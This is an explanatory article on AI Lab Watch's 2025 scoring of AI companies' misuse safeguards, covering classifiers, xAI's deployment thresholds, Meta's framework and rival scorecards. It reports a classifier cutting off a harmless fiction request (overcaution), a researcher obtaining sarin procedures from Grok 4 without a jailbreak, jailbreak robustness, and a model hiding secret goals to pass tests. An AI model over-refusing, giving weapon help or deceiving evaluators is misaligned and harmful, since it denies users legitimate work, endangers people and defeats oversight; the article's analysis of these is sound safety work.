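He also moved some detail to a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, which he announced with the new scorecard. The site first covered companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. He planned to cover their safeguards too, "especially now that a company has said its safeguards are load-bearing", according to AI Lab Watch. A safeguard is load-bearing if the model would be unsafe to offer without it. Until that spring, companies had argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

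### The misuse prevention scores

The category weight was 12% in July 2025. Stein-Perlman changed three labs' scores between then and the last version of the site.

| Lab | Score on 13 July 2025 | Score in the last version | Points added to the July total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% | 1.44 |
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | 0.60 |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 4% | 0.48 |
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| xAI | 0% | 1% | 0 |
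| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 0 |

His August post gives the best account of the differences, though he wrote it after the July scores and did not go through the criteria one by one.

Anthropic had a head start on misuse prevention. In May it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic was still evaluating whether the model needed these safeguards and said it might return to its lighter protections. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of its classifier-based plan and decent evidence that the safeguards were pretty robust, but not a complete argument that the model was safe.

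The classifiers also blocked harmless requests. Kaj Sotala, a reader of the August post, asked Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the chat shut down in the middle of a sentence about "biological monitoring". Sotala suspected that the setting's genetically engineered catgirls had triggered the filter.

OpenAI had a similar plan, and Stein-Perlman thought its evidence was decent, though weaker than Anthropic's. It released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, both with new biological safeguards, which probably explains why its score rose from 5% to 9%. Google DeepMind also used classifiers for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, but its report included almost no information about them and did not specify that they blocked bad outputs. Google DeepMind's score stayed at 4%, which is consistent with the scorecard's reliance on public information.

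The only reason Stein-Perlman gave in August for Microsoft's and DeepSeek's scores was that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were "doing basically nothing on safety". Microsoft had published a policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which METR included in its comparison of twelve companies' policies, so publishing a framework was not enough to earn a point here. DeepSeek was not among the twelve.

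The scores look harsh next to his comments. Anthropic scored 14% even though he said it had "decent evidence" for its safeguards. This may be because he thought almost all the risk came from future models, so current safeguards were mainly evidence of whether a company was honest and on track. He was also unsure whether some companies kept their safeguards on all the time.

The labs' protection against theft was less convincing. Stein-Perlman thought they needed level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND to keep criminals from stealing and spreading current models. DeepMind said it had reached level 2, which he believed but considered inadequate. He guessed that OpenAI was slightly above level 2. Anthropic said it was protected against organised cybercrime groups, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights.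 Anthropic had added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard.

### xAI's thresholds for deployment

xAI (2025) published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August, some weeks after releasing its model Grok 4. The framework has two numerical conditions for deploying a model. It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

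xAI developed the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also named five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon where its models should not give substantial help, including planning an attack and getting around controls on supplies, and said that filters monitored conversations for these topics. Trusted users, such as safety auditors, could get exemptions. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training and instructing the model to refuse, because outside tests had put its models below a human professional.

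In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman agreed that a limit on dangerous answers was "on the right track". But xAI did not specify whether the limit applied when users tried jailbreaks, and it measured the rate of dangerous answers on a fixed set of questions. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 attacks would easily pass the test, but anyone who knows the one attack that works could use it every time. He wanted xAI to have people attack the safeguards and to plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks quickly.

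According to xAI, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, even with a jailbreak. About a week after xAI published this, Stein-Perlman asked the model for detailed procedures for making sarin, a nerve agent, and it complied without a jailbreak. It stopped doing so soon afterwards, apparently because xAI had started to filter certain words. Stein-Perlman allowed in his August post that the safeguards might be deliberately narrow. A single prompt can't establish how often Grok 4 answers harmful queries, but it shows that the safeguards missed an obvious request about a chemical weapon.

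Stein-Perlman criticized the second condition more strongly. In MASK, a model gets the same question twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. He saw little connection between that kind of lie and a model with its own secret goals behaving well in tests so that the company would deploy it. The limit was also generous, since a model that evaded most of the questions and lied in 49% of cases would pass.

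xAI's conditions show a weakness in the 2024 approach of giving credit for a named test result. xAI named two specific results that would prevent a deployment of any kind, and anyone with the test data could check them. But a model could pass both and still be dangerous, so a grader has to ask whether the test measures the right thing as well as whether the lab has set a number.

xAI did not reply to the post, and Stein-Perlman had heard no disagreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him in *AI #132 Part 2*, but largely by quoting him. Mowshowitz also quoted a more favourable view of one safeguard. Wyatt Walls, who published xAI's new instructions to Grok 4, expected them to make jailbreaks materially harder and deter many people, though not the skilled ones.

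The first version of Grok 4's model card, a document describing the model and its tests, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found a plausible risk that the model, without safeguards, could help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. A day or two later, xAI removed every mention of the institute without announcing it, but kept the reassuring claim that third-party tests had found limited cyber abilities. Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI had made the change and called it somewhat suspicious.

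### Meta's framework and its release threshold

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025, a few months before the rewrite. The framework partly answered Stein-Perlman's 2024 question about when the company would stop releasing weights.

Meta would rate a potentially dangerous model as moderate, high or critical risk. If the model gave people significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, Meta would have to reduce the risk before any external release. If it could not, and the model would "uniquely enable" the catastrophe, Meta would stop development. In his post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, Stein-Perlman read this as mostly meaning that Meta would not publish the weights of a dangerous model and would offer it only through an API, if at all. Meta's list of possible safeguards fits that reading because it includes measures that only work while Meta runs the model, such as filtering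 misuse and blocking users by location.

He was not impressed with the details, because the commitment was very high-level and the threshold for cyberattacks seemed very high. "Significant" help is also a matter of judgment, so two people could disagree about whether Meta should publish, given the same test results. Meta described the framework as a first iteration that it expected to update.

Meta's framework would have given it a much stronger claim to the first criterion's points under the 2024 scorecard than it had at the launch, though a strict grader could still have refused them. The framework earned Meta no points for misuse prevention under the 2025 scorecard.

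Meta took a different approach when it published the weights of its Code World Model in 2025. It tested the model, found it weaker than other open models and inferred that the release was safe. This is reasonable because a weaker model adds little to what people can already download, but under such a rule the acceptable level of danger rises whenever another company publishes something stronger. Stein-Perlman called the tests Meta's best so far but criticised the assumption that a malicious user would probably not be an expert. Meta had relied on it to justify not testing whether someone could retrain the model to be harmful. He pointed out that an expert could retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

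### How much misuse prevention counted

Anthropic's overall score in July can be worked out from the seven rows on the home page.

| Category | Category weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
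| Risk info sharing | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **27.47** |

The site rounded Anthropic's score to 27%. More than three quarters of that came from risk assessment and safety research. If Anthropic had scored zero for misuse prevention, it would still have come first with 26%, five points ahead of Google DeepMind.

Anders Lindström, a commenter on the announcement, liked the breakdown of each company's position but asked Stein-Perlman to drop the percentages because it was "silly to give a score based on guesswork". Readers voted heavily against the comment, but nobody in the thread answered it directly. In reply to a similar complaint, Stein-Perlman said he knew of no great way to make the numbers less prominent while keeping their value. One of the site's designers suggested looking for the categories where the labs differed most.

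Lindström's point about small differences applies to the gap between OpenAI's 5% and DeepMind's 4% for misuse prevention, which was worth 0.12 points overall and means little. The order of the leading labs is more reliable. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would average about 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, so the top three do not depend on Stein-Perlman's category weights, though they still depend on his choice of categories and his scores within them.

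### Other scorecards from 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) also put Anthropic first that July, with a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C-, xAI and Meta a D each, and DeepSeek an F. The two scorecards differed mainly on second place, which AI Lab Watch gave to DeepMind. In the index, OpenAI scored higher than DeepMind on current harms and on governance and accountability, which AI Lab Watch did not grade as categories. DeepMind scored higher on existential safety, the part of the index closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns, with a D- to OpenAI's F.

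In 2025, researchers graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. Microsoft and Meta each scored at least 60%, compared with 3% and 5% on AI Lab Watch. The researchers used public information to check whether each company had done what it promised, with 30 indicators based on eight commitments on product safety, security and public trust. Stein-Perlman scored companies on what he thought they should do to avert a catastrophe, whether or not they had promised to do it. The two results are compatible because a company can keep a modest promise in full and still have no plan for a model that could help build a biological weapon.

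### Release practice since September 2025

Several labs have changed how they release models since Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site. Meta now keeps some models in its Muse family closed, and a category on API misuse would apply to those as it does to OpenAI's.

Anthropic went further with its Mythos model in 2026, giving access only to selected companies so they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. This resembles the first stage of a staged release, when only trusted users have access. But Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, comparable in capability. The security company Aisle also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Restricting one model does less to prevent misuse when customers can get similar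 capabilities elsewhere. The article also suggests a commercial motive, since Mythos was very expensive to run and Anthropic did not seem to have the resources for a general release.

Stein-Perlman noted in August 2025 that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that these three and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached their red lines, and that some of them cited competitors. No company got better than a C- for existential safety, and most got a D or lower. The reviewers gave some credit for Anthropic's classifiers and for Meta's new provisions on losing control of a model, but judged such efforts "entirely inadequate".
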